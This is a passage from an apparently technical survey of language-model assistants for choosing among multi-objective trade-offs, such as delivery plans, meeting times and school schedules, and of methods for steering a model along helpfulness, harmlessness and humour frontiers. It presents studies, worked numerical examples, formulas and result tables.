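A quick test would have caught this. Whenever the solver returns a plan, the software can score all earlier plans with the same formula. If an old plan scores better and meets the same limits, the solver has missed a better plan. Among the 16 requests in the two courier sessions that Ceyhan reports, this test flags only the plan with 10 minutes of pickup delay. The test can't detect a better plan that the solver has never found, so a second solver or a longer search is worthwhile for important decisions.

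A user can also ask for something that excludes the best plan. ParetoChat lets users restrict a search to values between those of two earlier plans, and Ceyhan notes that the result can be optimal only within those limits. Suppose a user of the delivery assistant asks for a cost between 14,500 and 25,000 euros and a time between 34 and 36 minutes. A search with equal weights returns (15,000, 35). The plan (14,000, 35) takes the same time and costs less, but the lower limit on cost excludes it. The assistant should treat that limit as a hint about where to search, since few users want to set a minimum on what they spend.

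When the solver misses a plan, what the assistant learns depends on how it interprets the user's choice. Suppose the solver misses (14,000, 35) and offers (15,000, 35) instead, and the user prefers (9,000, 36). This shows that a minute is worth less than 6,000 euros to them, which remains true when someone finds the cheaper plan. But if the assistant assumes that it showed the true frontier, which includes (14,000, 35), it will record a limit of 5,000 euros. It would then never recommend (14,000, 35) to a user who values a minute at 5,500 euros, although that plan suits them best.

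### Objectives that nobody listed

An assistant can show the exact frontier for cost and time, but it's the wrong frontier if the user also cares about something else. Miettinen and colleagues warn that the real set of Pareto optimal outcomes may remain unknown if the problem leaves out an objective. Ceyhan describes this as a limitation of ParetoChat, which assumes that the listed objectives cover everything relevant and doesn't systematically look for hidden ones.

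If the software leaves out an objective, it can hide the best plan. It deletes the plan (15,000, 35) because it looks worse than (14,000, 35). But if the deleted plan leaves ten fewer orders late, and the user would pay 300 euros to avoid each late order, that plan is better by the equivalent of 2,000 euros.

A missing objective can also distort the price that the assistant infers. Suppose a manager values a minute at 3,000 euros and knows from experience that the plan at (25,000 euros, 34 minutes) will leave 30 fewer orders late than the one at (14,000 euros, 35 minutes). The faster plan costs 11,000 euros more, but the manager chooses it because the saved minute is worth 3,000 euros to them and the reduction in late orders is worth 9,000. The assistant sees only cost and time, so it concludes that a minute is worth at least 11,000 euros. The next day, it chooses a plan that saves a minute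 for an extra 10,000 euros without changing the number of late orders. The manager loses the equivalent of 7,000 euros because that minute is worth only 3,000 to them.

More choices of the same kind won't reveal this error, because the faster plan always has fewer late orders too. The assistant would have to ask the user to choose between equally fast plans with different numbers of late orders.

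The clearest sign that the frontier is wrong is a user preferring a plan that is worse on at least one listed objective and better on none. If someone picks (15,000, 35) over (14,000, 35), they have either made a mistake or noticed something that isn't in the table. An assistant that hides such plans will never see this sign, so it makes sense to show one occasionally and to describe plans by more than their scores. Repeated rejections are a weaker sign. ParetoChat is designed to recognize them as possible frustration, and it could respond by asking what the numbers leave out. But it doesn't let users change the problem, for example by adding constraints, so someone on the technical side would have to add the missing objective.

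### Options the assistant leaves out

An assistant that shows three or four plans always leaves some out. This is harmless if the user wouldn't have wanted the omitted plans and the assistant remembers what it showed.

Suppose a user values a minute at 9,500 euros, which makes (14,000, 35) the best plan on the frontier. The assistant shows only (9,000, 36), (25,000, 34) and (100,000, 30), and the user picks (25,000, 34). From that choice among three plans, the assistant can infer that a minute is worth between 8,000 and 18,750 euros to the user. If it assumes that the user considered the whole frontier, it infers a range of 11,000 to 18,750 euros, which excludes the true value of 9,500.

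Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied this type of mistake. They give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices. In their model, the probability that a person picks option c from a set C is

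P(c | θ, C) = exp(β r_θ(c)) / Σ exp(β r_θ(c′))

where the sum runs over all options c′ in C, r_θ(c) is the value of c to a person with preferences θ, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. The person chooses from one set, and the robot may reason as if they had chosen from another.

Freedman and colleagues simulated people showing a robot a route across a grid, and the robot had to infer from it how they felt about lava and long routes. They measured regret, or how much worse the robot's later routes were than if it had known the real set of options. The median regret was zero for every type of mistake about the options, so a wrong assumption often made no difference to the robot's behaviour. They also proved that the harm and benefit of these mistakes cancel out on average if the person would choose the same option from the real set and the assumed one, and each set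 is equally likely to be mistaken for the other.

Average regret was much higher, at 2.06, when the person couldn't choose the best option, the robot thought they could, and the person's and robot's sets each contained options missing from the other. The person's choice can then be the worst option in the robot's set, and the robot may learn the opposite of what the person wants. By comparison, average regret was 0.23 when the robot's set contained all the person's options and more.

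The same thing can happen with the delivery plans. A user who values a minute at only 3,000 euros sees (25,000, 34) and (100,000, 30) and picks the cheaper one. A logging error records the options as (9,000, 36), (14,000, 35) and (25,000, 34), so the assistant treats the user's choice as the most expensive of three plans and infers that they value a minute at more than 11,000 euros.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming a large set of options, and perhaps ask the person which options they considered. Their evidence comes from small simulated worlds, mostly with randomly chosen sets, as they acknowledge. An assistant with a screen has an easier solution, which is to log exactly which plans it displayed. The log rules out plans the user couldn't have chosen, though it doesn't show which of the displayed plans they noticed.

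An assistant might also leave out plans because someone profits from the omission. Suppose its operator earns a commission on cost and removes (14,000, 35). The user who values a minute at 9,500 euros now picks (25,000, 34), paying 11,000 euros more than under the removed plan to save one minute, a net loss equivalent to 1,500 euros. If the assistant then treats this as a choice from the whole frontier, it will conclude that the user would pay more than 11,000 euros to save a minute. The operator can use that figure to justify showing expensive plans next time. Freedman and colleagues studied the same faulty inference when it results from mistakes rather than deception.

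Most of the remedies above don't help here. All three plans on the screen are real and Pareto optimal, so checking them doesn't reveal that another plan is missing. Projection doesn't help either if the operator controls the solver, because the operator can leave out the same plan again. The user needs a way to test what the assistant says is impossible. They could ask for the lowest cost at 35 minutes or less. If the assistant answers 25,000 euros, one cheaper plan within that time limit, from an independent solver, a competitor or last week's records, is enough to prove it wrong.

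## Language-model assistants that search for a compromise with the user

With a language-model assistant, a user can complain that a plan is too slow instead of learning how to set a reference point or classify objectives. The model translates the complaint into a target, limit or weight for the solver. This removes much of the technical burden of older interactive methods, but the user depends on the model to interpret each request correctly and may not notice when it doesn't.

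### From a sentence to a formula

ParetoChat, the delivery company's assistant, splits the work among several language-model components with separate instructions. The first classifies each message as feedback, a request or both. For a request, another component looks up the objectives, the scalarizing functions that the solver supports and the plans found so far. It then chooses a function and fills in its parameters. An ordinary solver finds the plan, and another component explains the result and asks the user for feedback. If the plan repeats an earlier one, ParetoChat tries up to three times to find a different one.

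Ceyhan demonstrates this in a four-round conversation about the 14 delivery plans. In the first round, equal weights produced a plan with a cost of 9,000 euros and a time of 36 minutes. In the second, a target of about 30 minutes produced a plan at 25,000 euros and 34 minutes. The user saved the first plan, complained that the cost of the second had risen too much, and asked for something in between. ParetoChat kept the equal weights but limited the search to costs between about 9,000 and 25,000 euros and times between 34 and 36 minutes, and the solver returned a plan at 14,000 euros and 35 minutes. In the last round, the user saved that plan and asked for a summary, which reported three plans explored and two saved.

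The third round worked because the instructions tell the language model to choose limits that exclude the two earlier plans. With equal weights and the same scaling as before, (9,000, 36) still scores slightly better than (14,000, 35), so a search that included both ends of the interval would have returned the plan the user already had. ParetoChat found a suitable compromise without learning anything about what a minute was worth to this user.

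The conversation contains some evidence of how much a minute is worth to the user. If value is linear, preferring (9,000, 36) to (25,000, 34) means that a minute is worth less than 8,000 euros to them. But the user saved both (9,000, 36) and (14,000, 35) without saying which was better, so the conversation doesn't show whether a minute is worth more or less than 5,000 euros to them, though one more question would have settled this.

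Ceyhan hopes to infer people's preferences from such session logs and pass those preferences to the software that assigns orders in real time, but the logs would currently be an imperfect source. ParetoChat records feedback only on the latest plan, so it can miss a useful remark about an earlier one. It may also save a plan because the user praised it, even if they never asked to save it.

### Two meanings of "minimize"

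The courier session in which strict priority led to a worse plan was one of two that Ceyhan ran on historical snapshots of the company's assignments. The company's solver supports only weighted sums and strict priorities, so ParetoChat couldn't set targets or limits. These are the first seven results from that session, in minutes:

| Request, paraphrased | What ParetoChat gave the solver | Delivery delay | Travel to pickup | Pickup delay |
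|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize travel | Strict priority for travel | 1,629 | 336 | 105 |
| Minimize delivery delay | Weights of 0.8 on delivery delay and 0.1 on each of the others | 288 | 633 | 4 |
| Minimize it further; what is the minimum? | The same weights | 288 | 633 | 4 |
| The same request again | Weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 | 285 | 668 | 4 |
| Minimize delivery delay with strict priority | Strict priority for delivery delay | 285 | 668 | 10 |
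| Minimize pickup delay | Strict priority for pickup delay | 2,034 | 853 | 0 |
| Find a balance | Equal weights | 368 | 476 | 4 |

With weights of 0.8 and 0.1, a minute of delivery delay counts as much as eight minutes of travel. Cutting the last three minutes of delay adds 35 minutes of travel, which is more than 8 × 3 = 24, so the solver kept the plan with 288 minutes. Weights of 0.9 and 0.05 raise the ratio to 18, and with those the solver accepted the trade. A user who asks for the minimum delay can't find it this way, because the answer depends on weights they didn't choose. ParetoChat used strict priority only when the user asked for it by its technical name, the lexicographic method, which a business user may not know.

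Giving an objective strict priority can also take a request too literally. Compared with the plan in the second row, removing the last four minutes of pickup delay raised delivery delay from 288 to 2,034 minutes and added 220 minutes of travel. The resulting plan is useful for learning where the limit is, but hardly anyone would want to use it. "Minimize" can mean either "show me the limit" or "give this more importance", and ParetoChat interpreted it inconsistently. Of the five plain requests to minimize a single objective across the two snapshots, it translated three into strict priorities and two into weighted sums.

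Ceyhan considers it essential to show users the chosen formula so that they can correct it. But a weight of 0.8 means little to someone who uses the assistant to avoid setting weights. The assistant could instead solve the problem under both readings and show both plans, as NIMBUS does. The user would then see that cutting delivery delay by three minutes adds 35 minutes of travel, and could choose a plan without knowing either formula.

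Requests for a plan "between" two earlier ones caused a subtler problem. Since the courier solver can't set limits on the objectives, ParetoChat's instructions tell it to average the weights behind the two earlier plans. When it did this in the last request of this session, the new plan fell between the earlier two on delivery delay and travel, but its pickup delay was 8 minutes, compared with 4 and 5 minutes for the earlier plans. In another request, one of the two plans had come from strict priority and had no weights, so the language model had to make some up.

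### Fewer outcomes, larger gaps

The courier sessions don't show whether users ended up with the best plan for them. To test this, Ceyhan had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that is now old, play the decision maker. It didn't know its value function, but it received a score for each outcome it saw and used the scores to decide what to request next, with a limit of 15 requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro also ran ParetoChat's components.

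The simulated decision maker used ParetoChat, NIMBUS and the reference point method on two types of problem. In knapsack problems, the solver chooses which items to pack within a weight limit. In set-partitioning problems, it selects groups so that every element belongs to exactly one selected group. Each setting had 30 runs, two for each combination of five problems and three sets of preference weights.

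The value function was either linear or the negative of a weighted sum of squared distances from the ideal point, so that large shortfalls hurt disproportionately. The study measured the final choice by its relative value gap:

(V_best − V_chosen) / (V_best − V_worst)

Here V_best and V_worst are the highest and lowest values on the frontier. A gap of 0 means the decision maker found the best outcome. In the delivery example, a user who values a minute at 7,000 euros and settles for (9,000, 36) instead of (14,000, 35) has a gap of about 0.02.

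| Problem | Value function | Outcomes examined: ParetoChat / NIMBUS / reference point | Average gap: ParetoChat / NIMBUS / reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, 2 objectives | Linear | 5.3 / 14.0 / 13.3 | 0.0084 / 0.0096 / 0.0282 |
| Knapsack, 3 objectives | Linear | 6.1 / 17.8 / 18.1 | 0.0415 / 0.0636 / 0.0160 |
| Knapsack, 4 objectives | Linear | 5.6 / 14.8 / 19.5 | 0.0646 / 0.0618 / 0.0158 |
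| Set partitioning, 2 objectives | Linear | 5.6 / 10.5 / 9.5 | 0.0043 / 0.0025 / 0.0035 |
| Knapsack, 2 objectives | Nonlinear | 6.6 / 18.8 / 15.0 | 0.0071 / 0.0018 / 0.0008 |
| Knapsack, 3 objectives | Nonlinear | 6.6 / 20.9 / 25.0 | 0.0329 / 0.0153 / 0.0071 |
| Knapsack, 4 objectives | Nonlinear | 5.4 / 15.7 / 21.5 | 0.0342 / 0.0254 / 0.0121 |
| Set partitioning, 2 objectives | Nonlinear | 5.7 / 10.6 / 8.7 | 0.0112 / 0.0012 / 0.0000 |

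With nonlinear values, ParetoChat had the largest gap on every type of problem. On three-objective knapsacks, about a sixth of frontier outcomes on average would have scored higher than ParetoChat's final choice, compared with about 2.5 percent for the reference point method. With linear values, the results were mixed. ParetoChat had the smallest gap on two-objective knapsacks and found the best outcome in 20 of 30 set-partitioning runs, one more than the reference point method. It often used weighted sums, which may have helped because they suit linear values.

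ParetoChat reduced the number of outcomes to examine because it returns one per request, while the other two methods can return several. It did not reduce the number of requests, which averaged between six and nine for all three methods. It was also slower, taking roughly 35 to 45 seconds per request, against 3 to 12 for the others. Examining fewer outcomes should save a person some effort, but they would also have to write each request and wait for the answer.

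Results improved when the instructions asked for at least 15 rounds. On knapsacks with linear values, the number of runs that found the best outcome rose from 1 to 9 with three objectives and from 5 to 7 with four. The average gaps fell to 0.017 and 0.036, respectively. The decision maker examined about 11 outcomes, and ParetoChat's share of the running time grew to about 11 minutes. Ceyhan acknowledges that few people would keep going that long.

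This comparison used a language model in place of human users, which probably favours the reference point method. The model received an exact score after each outcome, so it could adjust numerical targets systematically, whereas the students in the 2024 experiment struggled to choose targets at all. The simulation may also overstate ParetoChat's performance, because a model may more easily understand requests written by another copy of itself. All the objectives had similar scales, so the study didn't test the scaling problem that makes "equal weights" ambiguous.

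### What a conversation adds

An assistant can translate the user's first request perfectly and still miss what the user wants, because people often mention a concern only when a plan violates it. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, measured how much a longer exchange helps. They generated 3,488 conversations about school start times in San Francisco. The assistant had to give each of 10 schools one of three start times, so there were 59,049 possible schedules.

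Language models played 436 stakeholders, such as parents and principals. Each cared about one school's start time, the largest number of students starting at once (a stand-in for bus costs) and the average change from current times. They described their concerns in everyday language and used a tool to check whether a schedule was the best possible for them. With GPT-4.1 on both sides and the best of four assistant designs, the results were as follows:

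| Interaction | Found a best schedule |
|---|---|
| One message and one answer | 16.7% |
| One message, with instructions to share everything relevant | 26.3% |
| Full conversation, 6.5 turns on average | 65.1% |

The middle row shows that holding back information explains only a small part of the difference. A stakeholder might ask for a later start, then object to the crowded buses only after seeing the resulting schedule. Stakeholders who spoke in precise, numerical terms did better than vague ones. But even they found a best schedule 33.5 percent of the time when they had to put everything in one message, compared with 73.4 percent in a conversation.

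These success rates are somewhat generous because Drossman and colleagues counted the best schedule that came up at any point, and the checking tool told the stakeholder when to stop. A real parent might see the best schedule and keep looking, or give up too early.

The assistant's design also affected how often it found a best schedule. A general chatbot that had no information about the district and wrote its own code did so in 31.4 percent of conversations. Giving it a description of the problem and running the solver automatically raised this to 50.2 percent. Converting the solver's raw output into a readable schedule raised it to 54.8 percent, partly because the language model had sometimes misread the output and presented a schedule that the solver hadn't produced. Replacing free-form code with four predefined operations raised it to 65.1 percent. The operations were to fix or forbid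 a school's start time, change the weights, cap an objective, and remove a constraint.

One conversation shows why free-form code is risky. The assistant offered a simulated principal the option of leaving some schools without a start time. The principal, who couldn't judge how this would affect the model, agreed, and the assistant wrote code that exempted one school from needing a start time. The fixed operations rule out this mistake, but they can't guarantee that the assistant picks the right operation. In its courier sessions, ParetoChat sent only valid formulas, but some answered the wrong question.

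Better language models reduce the need for such scaffolding. With GPT-5, the general chatbot succeeded in 44.7 percent of conversations and the most structured design in 63.3 percent, a difference of about 19 percentage points, down from about 34. GPT-5 is no longer current, so the difference may be even smaller today. A more capable model can write better code, but it still lacks information about concerns the user hasn't thought of yet.

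### Estimating preferences from text

ParetoChat turns each request into a new search. Other systems use the user's words to estimate what the user wants, then search with that estimate.

LISTEN, the system tested on the university exam timetable, needs only one written description of what the user wants. Jovine and colleagues built two versions for choosing from a fixed list. LISTEN-U asks a language model for weights, finds the option with the highest weighted sum, shows the model that option and asks it to revise the weights. LISTEN-T runs a tournament in which the language model picks one option from each of several random batches, then chooses among the winners. Neither version consults the user again, so the language model critiques its own choices on the user's behalf.

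The researchers tested both versions on flights, headphones and exam timetables, using one expert's ranking in each case as the correct answer. Both generally did at least as well as simpler automatic methods, such as asking the language model to rank the whole list at once. To predict when weights would work, the researchers drew 10,000 random sets of weights and counted how often the winning option was among the expert's favourites. This happened for 34 percent of the sets in one flight problem but only 0.15 percent in the timetable problem. LISTEN-U did best when the share was high. When the researchers removed strict requirements, such as a firm budget, from the headphone description, the share rose from 5.5 to 24.4 percent and LISTEN-U's choices improved significantly.

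LISTEN-T doesn't assume that value is linear, but it can miss options by chance. With 24 batches of 32, each of the 4,938 timetables has only about a 14 percent chance of appearing in at least one batch. The tournament can find a good timetable, but the best one usually won't be in any batch.

Jovine and colleagues also gave the written descriptions to four other people and asked them to choose. Some of their choices were excellent, but many weren't among the expert's favourites. Four people are too few for a reliable comparison with the software, but their choices suggest that a single description can leave out so much that even a careful human reader picks the wrong option.

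LILO goes back to the user in every round. It asks questions about the outcomes so far, and a language model uses all the answers to judge which outcome of each pair the user would prefer. These judgments train a Gaussian process, which then suggests what to try next. The model allows for mistaken judgments by assuming that the probability of preferring outcome y to y′ is

Φ((g(y) − g(y′)) / (√2 λ))

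where g is the user's unknown value function, λ is the amount of noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two equally good outcomes give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as the difference in value grows.

In tests on 10 simulated problems, Kobalczyk and colleagues found that one message per round could do better than 8 to 16 direct comparisons. A sentence such as "safety matters most once the car is light enough" applies to many outcomes, while a comparison covers only two. The advantage was greatest in the early rounds and shrank as comparisons accumulated. The language model was also more reliable when it judged pairs than when it scored each outcome.

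A real user's messages may be less informative than the simulated user's. The language model that played the user had a written description of the true value function, so it could explain preferences that a person might still be working out. LILO could also become overconfident, because it can derive 64 judgments per round from a handful of answers. If its language model misunderstands one sentence, many of those judgments will be wrong in the same way.

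PEBOL asks simpler questions. Austin, Korikov and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation*, designed it to recommend items such as restaurants from their written descriptions. The system keeps a separate belief about how much the user would like each item, in the form of a Beta distribution with parameters α and β and an average of α / (α + β). Both parameters start at 1. After each yes-or-no answer, a smaller language model estimates the probability w that the item's description fits the stated preference, and the system updates:

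α ← α + w, β ← β + (1 − w)

If the user says they like outdoor seating, the average for a restaurant with w = 0.9 rises from 0.5 to 1.9 / 3, or about 0.63, and the average for one with w = 0.2 falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The system then chooses an item that looks promising or uncertain and asks about one of its features. This keeps it from repeatedly asking about the same preference, as a plain chatbot did in one of the published examples.

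After ten questions about 100 restaurants, PEBOL scored 0.27 on a measure that gives 1 if the right item is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second, and so on down to tenth place, and 0 otherwise. The best language model used on its own scored 0.17. The lead was smaller for films (0.18 against 0.15) and recipes (0.17 against 0.16), and all the language models are now old. Each simulated user liked exactly one item and answered only yes or no, so the experiment tests whether the system can identify a taste, but not whether it can learn how much more someone would pay for a better restaurant.

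### Ten people and a calendar

The meeting scheduler MeetMate is the only system described here that people used in conversation. Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *I Want It That Way*, first asked 64 employees of a large technology company to keep a diary of the meetings they scheduled. The participants recorded 211 preferences, such as needing a break beforehand or having to collect a child. They left the meeting's length out of 57 percent of their first requests. Much of what mattered to them was also missing from their calendars.

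MeetMate turns each preference into a short piece of code that checks whether a meeting time t satisfies it. The result fᵢ(t) is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The software chooses the time with the highest total

Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(t)

The user never states the weights wᵢ. A language model ranks the preferences, and the software sets the weights so that higher-ranked ones take priority. The user's wording affects the ranking. In one example, a preference was ranked first when worded with "needs" and fourth when worded with "if possible". A casual choice of words can therefore decide which preference is sacrificed, and users couldn't see the ranking.

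Ten of the diarists then used MeetMate to schedule meetings for a fictitious company. They generally found it easy to express themselves, and some discovered preferences along the way. One had insisted on the first available time, then turned down a late-afternoon slot because their working day had started at 7 a.m. Seven of the ten preferred to see several suggestions at once, which would let them compare alternatives without asking for each one.

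Lawless and colleagues logged 14 language-model errors during these sessions. Six were faulty code, including a reversed inequality that turned "after 11" into "before 11". Two arose because the system and the user defined a term differently. For example, MeetMate counted a meeting as in the afternoon if it ended after noon, while the user expected it to start after one o'clock. In the other six, the model misjudged whether the system could handle a request, took the wrong action or ignored part of a message. Better models should make fewer coding errors, but they will still have to ask what users mean by terms like "afternoon".

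Users couldn't easily spot these errors. When reversed code broke one participant's request for a meeting within 24 hours, the participant came up with a plausible but wrong explanation of how the system counted time. Another participant had to write the same preference in four different ways. The study was a design exercise with challenging tasks, and the researchers deliberately reported no success rates. It therefore can't show whether people reached better outcomes by chatting than they would have with targets or sliders. It does show how hard it is to recover from a misunderstanding. When MeetMate repeated a suggestion, participants often couldn't tell whether it had misread their request or couldn't act on it.

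## Language models whose own behaviour can be moved along a frontier

MeetMate's users made tradeoffs about meetings. When a language model gives advice or tells jokes, there can be tradeoffs between qualities of the response itself. A thorough answer may be dull, and a very cautious one may be useless. Researchers have built models that users can set to different tradeoffs between such qualities. Most of these models require a weight for each quality, which is the input that interactive methods were designed to avoid.

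### Scoring a response

Delivery time comes in minutes, but somebody or something has to judge helpfulness, harmlessness or humour. Researchers mostly use reward models, which are neural networks that read a prompt and a response and return a score. Developers train a reward model on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, give the usual formula for the probability that response a is preferred to response b for prompt x:

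P(a preferred to b | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, b) − r(x, a)))

Here r is the score, and a lead of two points gives a probability of 88 percent. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so a score has no natural zero, and a point of helpfulness has meaning only within the reward model that produced it.

When each objective has its own reward model, a language model's position on the frontier is its average score from each reward model over many prompts. Higher scores are better, unlike in the delivery example. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) shows how a model's answer changes along such a frontier when a user asks which animals they can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it adds that the user should check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness,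 it refuses to answer.

### From one model per tradeoff to one model for all

The most direct approach is to train a separate model for each weight vector w, so eleven tradeoffs take eleven training runs. Reinforcement learning adjusts each model to raise its weighted score, Σ wₘrₘ, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Rewarded soups, which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2023, need only one specialist model per objective. To serve a user with weights w, the software averages the specialists' parameters:

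θ(w) = Σ wₘθ⁽ᵐ⁾

If a parameter is 0.2 in the helpful specialist and 0.6 in the funny one, averaging them with weights of 75:25 gives 0.3. This takes little compute, but the averaged network, or soup, is not guaranteed to be on the frontier. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested soups on a simulated treasure hunt that trades treasure against time. The soups' outcomes were almost perfectly evenly spaced, but they fell short of the frontier. In a text summarization task, soups did far worse than separately trained models. Their hypervolume, which is the size of the region of outcomes that a set of solutions beats, was 0.75, compared with 3.76 for the separately trained models.

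Multi-objective decoding, from 2024, keeps the specialists separate and mixes their probabilities for each next token, the word or piece of a word that the model adds:

p(token) ∝ Π pₘ(token)^wₘ

Suppose the helpful specialist would begin an answer to a risky question with "Sure" 80 percent of the time and "Sorry" 20 percent, while the harmless specialist would use "Sure" 10 percent of the time and "Sorry" 90 percent. Weighting them equally gives √(0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.28 for "Sure" and √(0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.42 for "Sorry", which rescale to 40 and 60 percent. The software has to run every specialist for every token.

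A third approach gives the weights to a single model as part of its input and varies them during training. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, call their version Multi-Objective Control (MOC). It puts each objective's weight in front of the prompt and trains the model to maximize

c₁ Σ pᵢJᵢ − c₂ max(0, MSE(R, p) − φ)

where p is the weight vector, Jᵢ is the usual training objective for reward i, R is the list of average rewards, MSE is the mean squared difference and φ is a tolerance. The method recalculates c₁ and c₂ during training to balance the two terms. The second term makes p partly a target, because a request for (0.7, 0.3) penalizes average rewards far from 0.7 and 0.3. MOC's weight vector is therefore already a restricted kind of reference point. Its levels must add up to one, so the user can't ask for a lot of both qualities.

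He et al. trained Llama models on two pairs of objectives. They compared MOC with soups, a separate model for each of five weight vectors, and Rewards-in-Context, a single model that learns by imitating responses labelled with their scores.

| Measure (higher is better) | Objectives | MOC | Soups | Separate models | Rewards-in-Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | Humour, helpfulness | 14.18 | 6.10 | 6.77 | 6.69 |
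| Hypervolume | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 10.22 | 8.91 | 9.05 | 9.26 |
| Rank correlation | Humour, helpfulness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Rank correlation | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Average distance between outcomes | Humour, helpfulness | 1.44 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.26 |
| Average distance between outcomes | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 1.60 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.36 |

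The rank correlation measures whether the balance of rewards shifts in the same order as the weights. MOC has no clear lead on this measure. Ten outcomes crowded at one end of the frontier could still score a perfect 1.00 if they were in the right order. MOC worked with weight vectors it had not seen in training.

A model that accepts any weights still needs training on the right ones. Lee and colleagues found that practising mostly on balanced weights was the best of three fixed choices for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst for humour and helpfulness. Their method, MAESTRO, therefore adds an adversary that keeps shifting the practice weights towards those with which the model currently scores worst:

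max over θ, min over α, of E[Σ wₘrₘ], with w drawn from Dirichlet(α)

A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over weight vectors, and its parameter α determines whether balanced or extreme vectors are more common. Lee and colleagues compared methods on three pairs of objectives using LLaMA-2-7B, an old model, and MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume on all three. On one pair, training MAESTRO took 9 GPU hours, compared with 19 for soups and 102 for eleven separate models.

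### Writing the weights in an ordinary prompt

A user could also tell a chatbot to be 70 percent helpful and 30 percent funny. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MATO* by changing the weights on helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2. The responses scored well but were poorly spread along the frontier. Luo and colleagues suggest that putting all the preferences in a single prompt makes it hard for the model to capture their relative importance. Models trained for different tradeoffs produced smooth, well-spread frontiers, though generally with lower scores.

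Two other experiments support this. Lee and colleagues gave the same weights to MAESTRO and to its untrained base model, and MAESTRO's responses covered four to five times the range. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote settings such as "formality: 2/7" into prompts. Raising a setting by one point raised a language-model judge's intensity rating by only 0.32 points on average. These experiments used small open models, so the strongest current models may follow numbers more closely.

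MATO keeps the prompts but gives each preference its own. It compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without preference k, and treats the difference as a reward:

Rₖ = β log [p(token | preference k) / p(token)]

It then mixes the separately prompted distributions in much the same way as multi-objective decoding, so it needs no specialists. While the response is being written, it also moves weight to neglected preferences:

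new wₖ ∝ initial wₖ × exp(−total Rₖ so far / τ)

Suppose the user sets equal weights, τ is 1, and the totals so far are 2 for helpfulness and 1 for humour. The weights for the next token become 27 percent for helpfulness and 73 percent for humour. This favours the preference with the lower total, but the weights being used are no longer the ones the user set. An assistant designed to learn from the session should record the responses as well as the setting.

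Luo and colleagues report that MATO achieves a much better frontier than the other methods that need no training. In a separate test with 945 queries and four preferences per query, GPT-4o scored responses from 1 to 5 on each preference. With Llama-3.1-8B, 73 percent of MATO's responses scored at least 3 on all four, compared with 66 percent for a plain prompt and 68 percent for the best competing method. MATO took 0.16 seconds per token, compared with 0.05 for a model trained for one tradeoff. At that speed, a 300-token response takes 48 seconds, which is a long wait each time a user adjusts the tradeoff.

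### Equal steps in weight, unequal steps in behaviour

A weight is easier to use as a control than as a statement of preference, because users with a slider don't need to know what 0.6 means. They can move it, read the response and move it again, much as in a navigation method. But this works well only if behaviour changes fairly steadily as the slider moves.

Jiang, Huang and Chen derive the relationship for a model that picks from a fixed list of responses. If training penalizes drift from the original probabilities P₀ with strength β, the best model chooses each response with probability

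P(response) ∝ P₀ × exp([wR₁ + (1 − w)R₂] / β)

Suppose there are two responses to a risky question, equally likely at first. A full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and a refusal scores the reverse. With β = 0.1, this happens as the weight on helpfulness rises:

| Weight on helpfulness | Chance of a full answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Below 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 1.8% |
| 0.4 | 11.9% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
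| 0.6 | 88.1% |
| 0.7 | 98.2% |
| 1 | Above 99.99% |

Moving the slider from 0.4 to 0.6 covers three quarters of the frontier, while moving it from 0 to 0.3 covers less than 2 percent. A user who starts at zero and notices no change may conclude that the slider is broken. At the middle setting, the average scores are perfectly balanced, but every response is one extreme or the other, so a user who wanted a careful partial answer would never see one.

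SURF corrects the uneven steps by measuring distance along the frontier. If f(w) is the outcome at weight w, the speed of travel is v(w) = ‖df/dw‖, and the share of the frontier covered so far is

Φ(w) = ∫₀ʷ v(u) du / ∫₀¹ v(u) du

To get N + 1 evenly spaced outcomes, the software uses the weights wₙ = Φ⁻¹(n/N). In the example, five evenly spaced outcomes need weights of about 0, 0.445, 0.5, 0.555 and 1. When there is no formula for Φ, SURF estimates it from the distances between computed outcomes, adjusts the weights and repeats.

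Jiang and colleagues tried this on a small Qwen model that summarized Reddit posts, balancing summary quality and factual accuracy. With evenly spaced weights, the longest gap between neighbouring outcomes was 5.9 times the shortest. With SURF the ratio was 2.9, though it varied widely between batches of prompts. A slider could use the same correction to show positions along the frontier instead of weights. The distances still depend on how the two scores are scaled, and equal distances in score may not feel equal to a reader.

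With more objectives, a weight vector can be interpreted in more than one way. Jiang, Sunder and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Pareto Steering for Multi-Task Speech LLMs*, trained a speech model to transcribe, add timestamps and translate. They interpret the weights p as specifying how far the model's losses should be from those of a specialist in each task. Task m's share of the total distance should be (1 − pₘ)/2, so more important tasks get smaller distances. During training, the software measures the actual shares and raises the weight of any task whose share is too large.

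Over six requests, this cut the average mismatch with the target shares to 0.091, from 0.240 when p was used directly as the training weights. But when the request put 60 percent of the weight on translation, the translation score fell slightly, from 32.9 to 32.5, while the timestamp error improved from 54 to 42 milliseconds. The model came closer to the researchers' definition of the request, but a user who mainly wanted good translations might not consider it an improvement.

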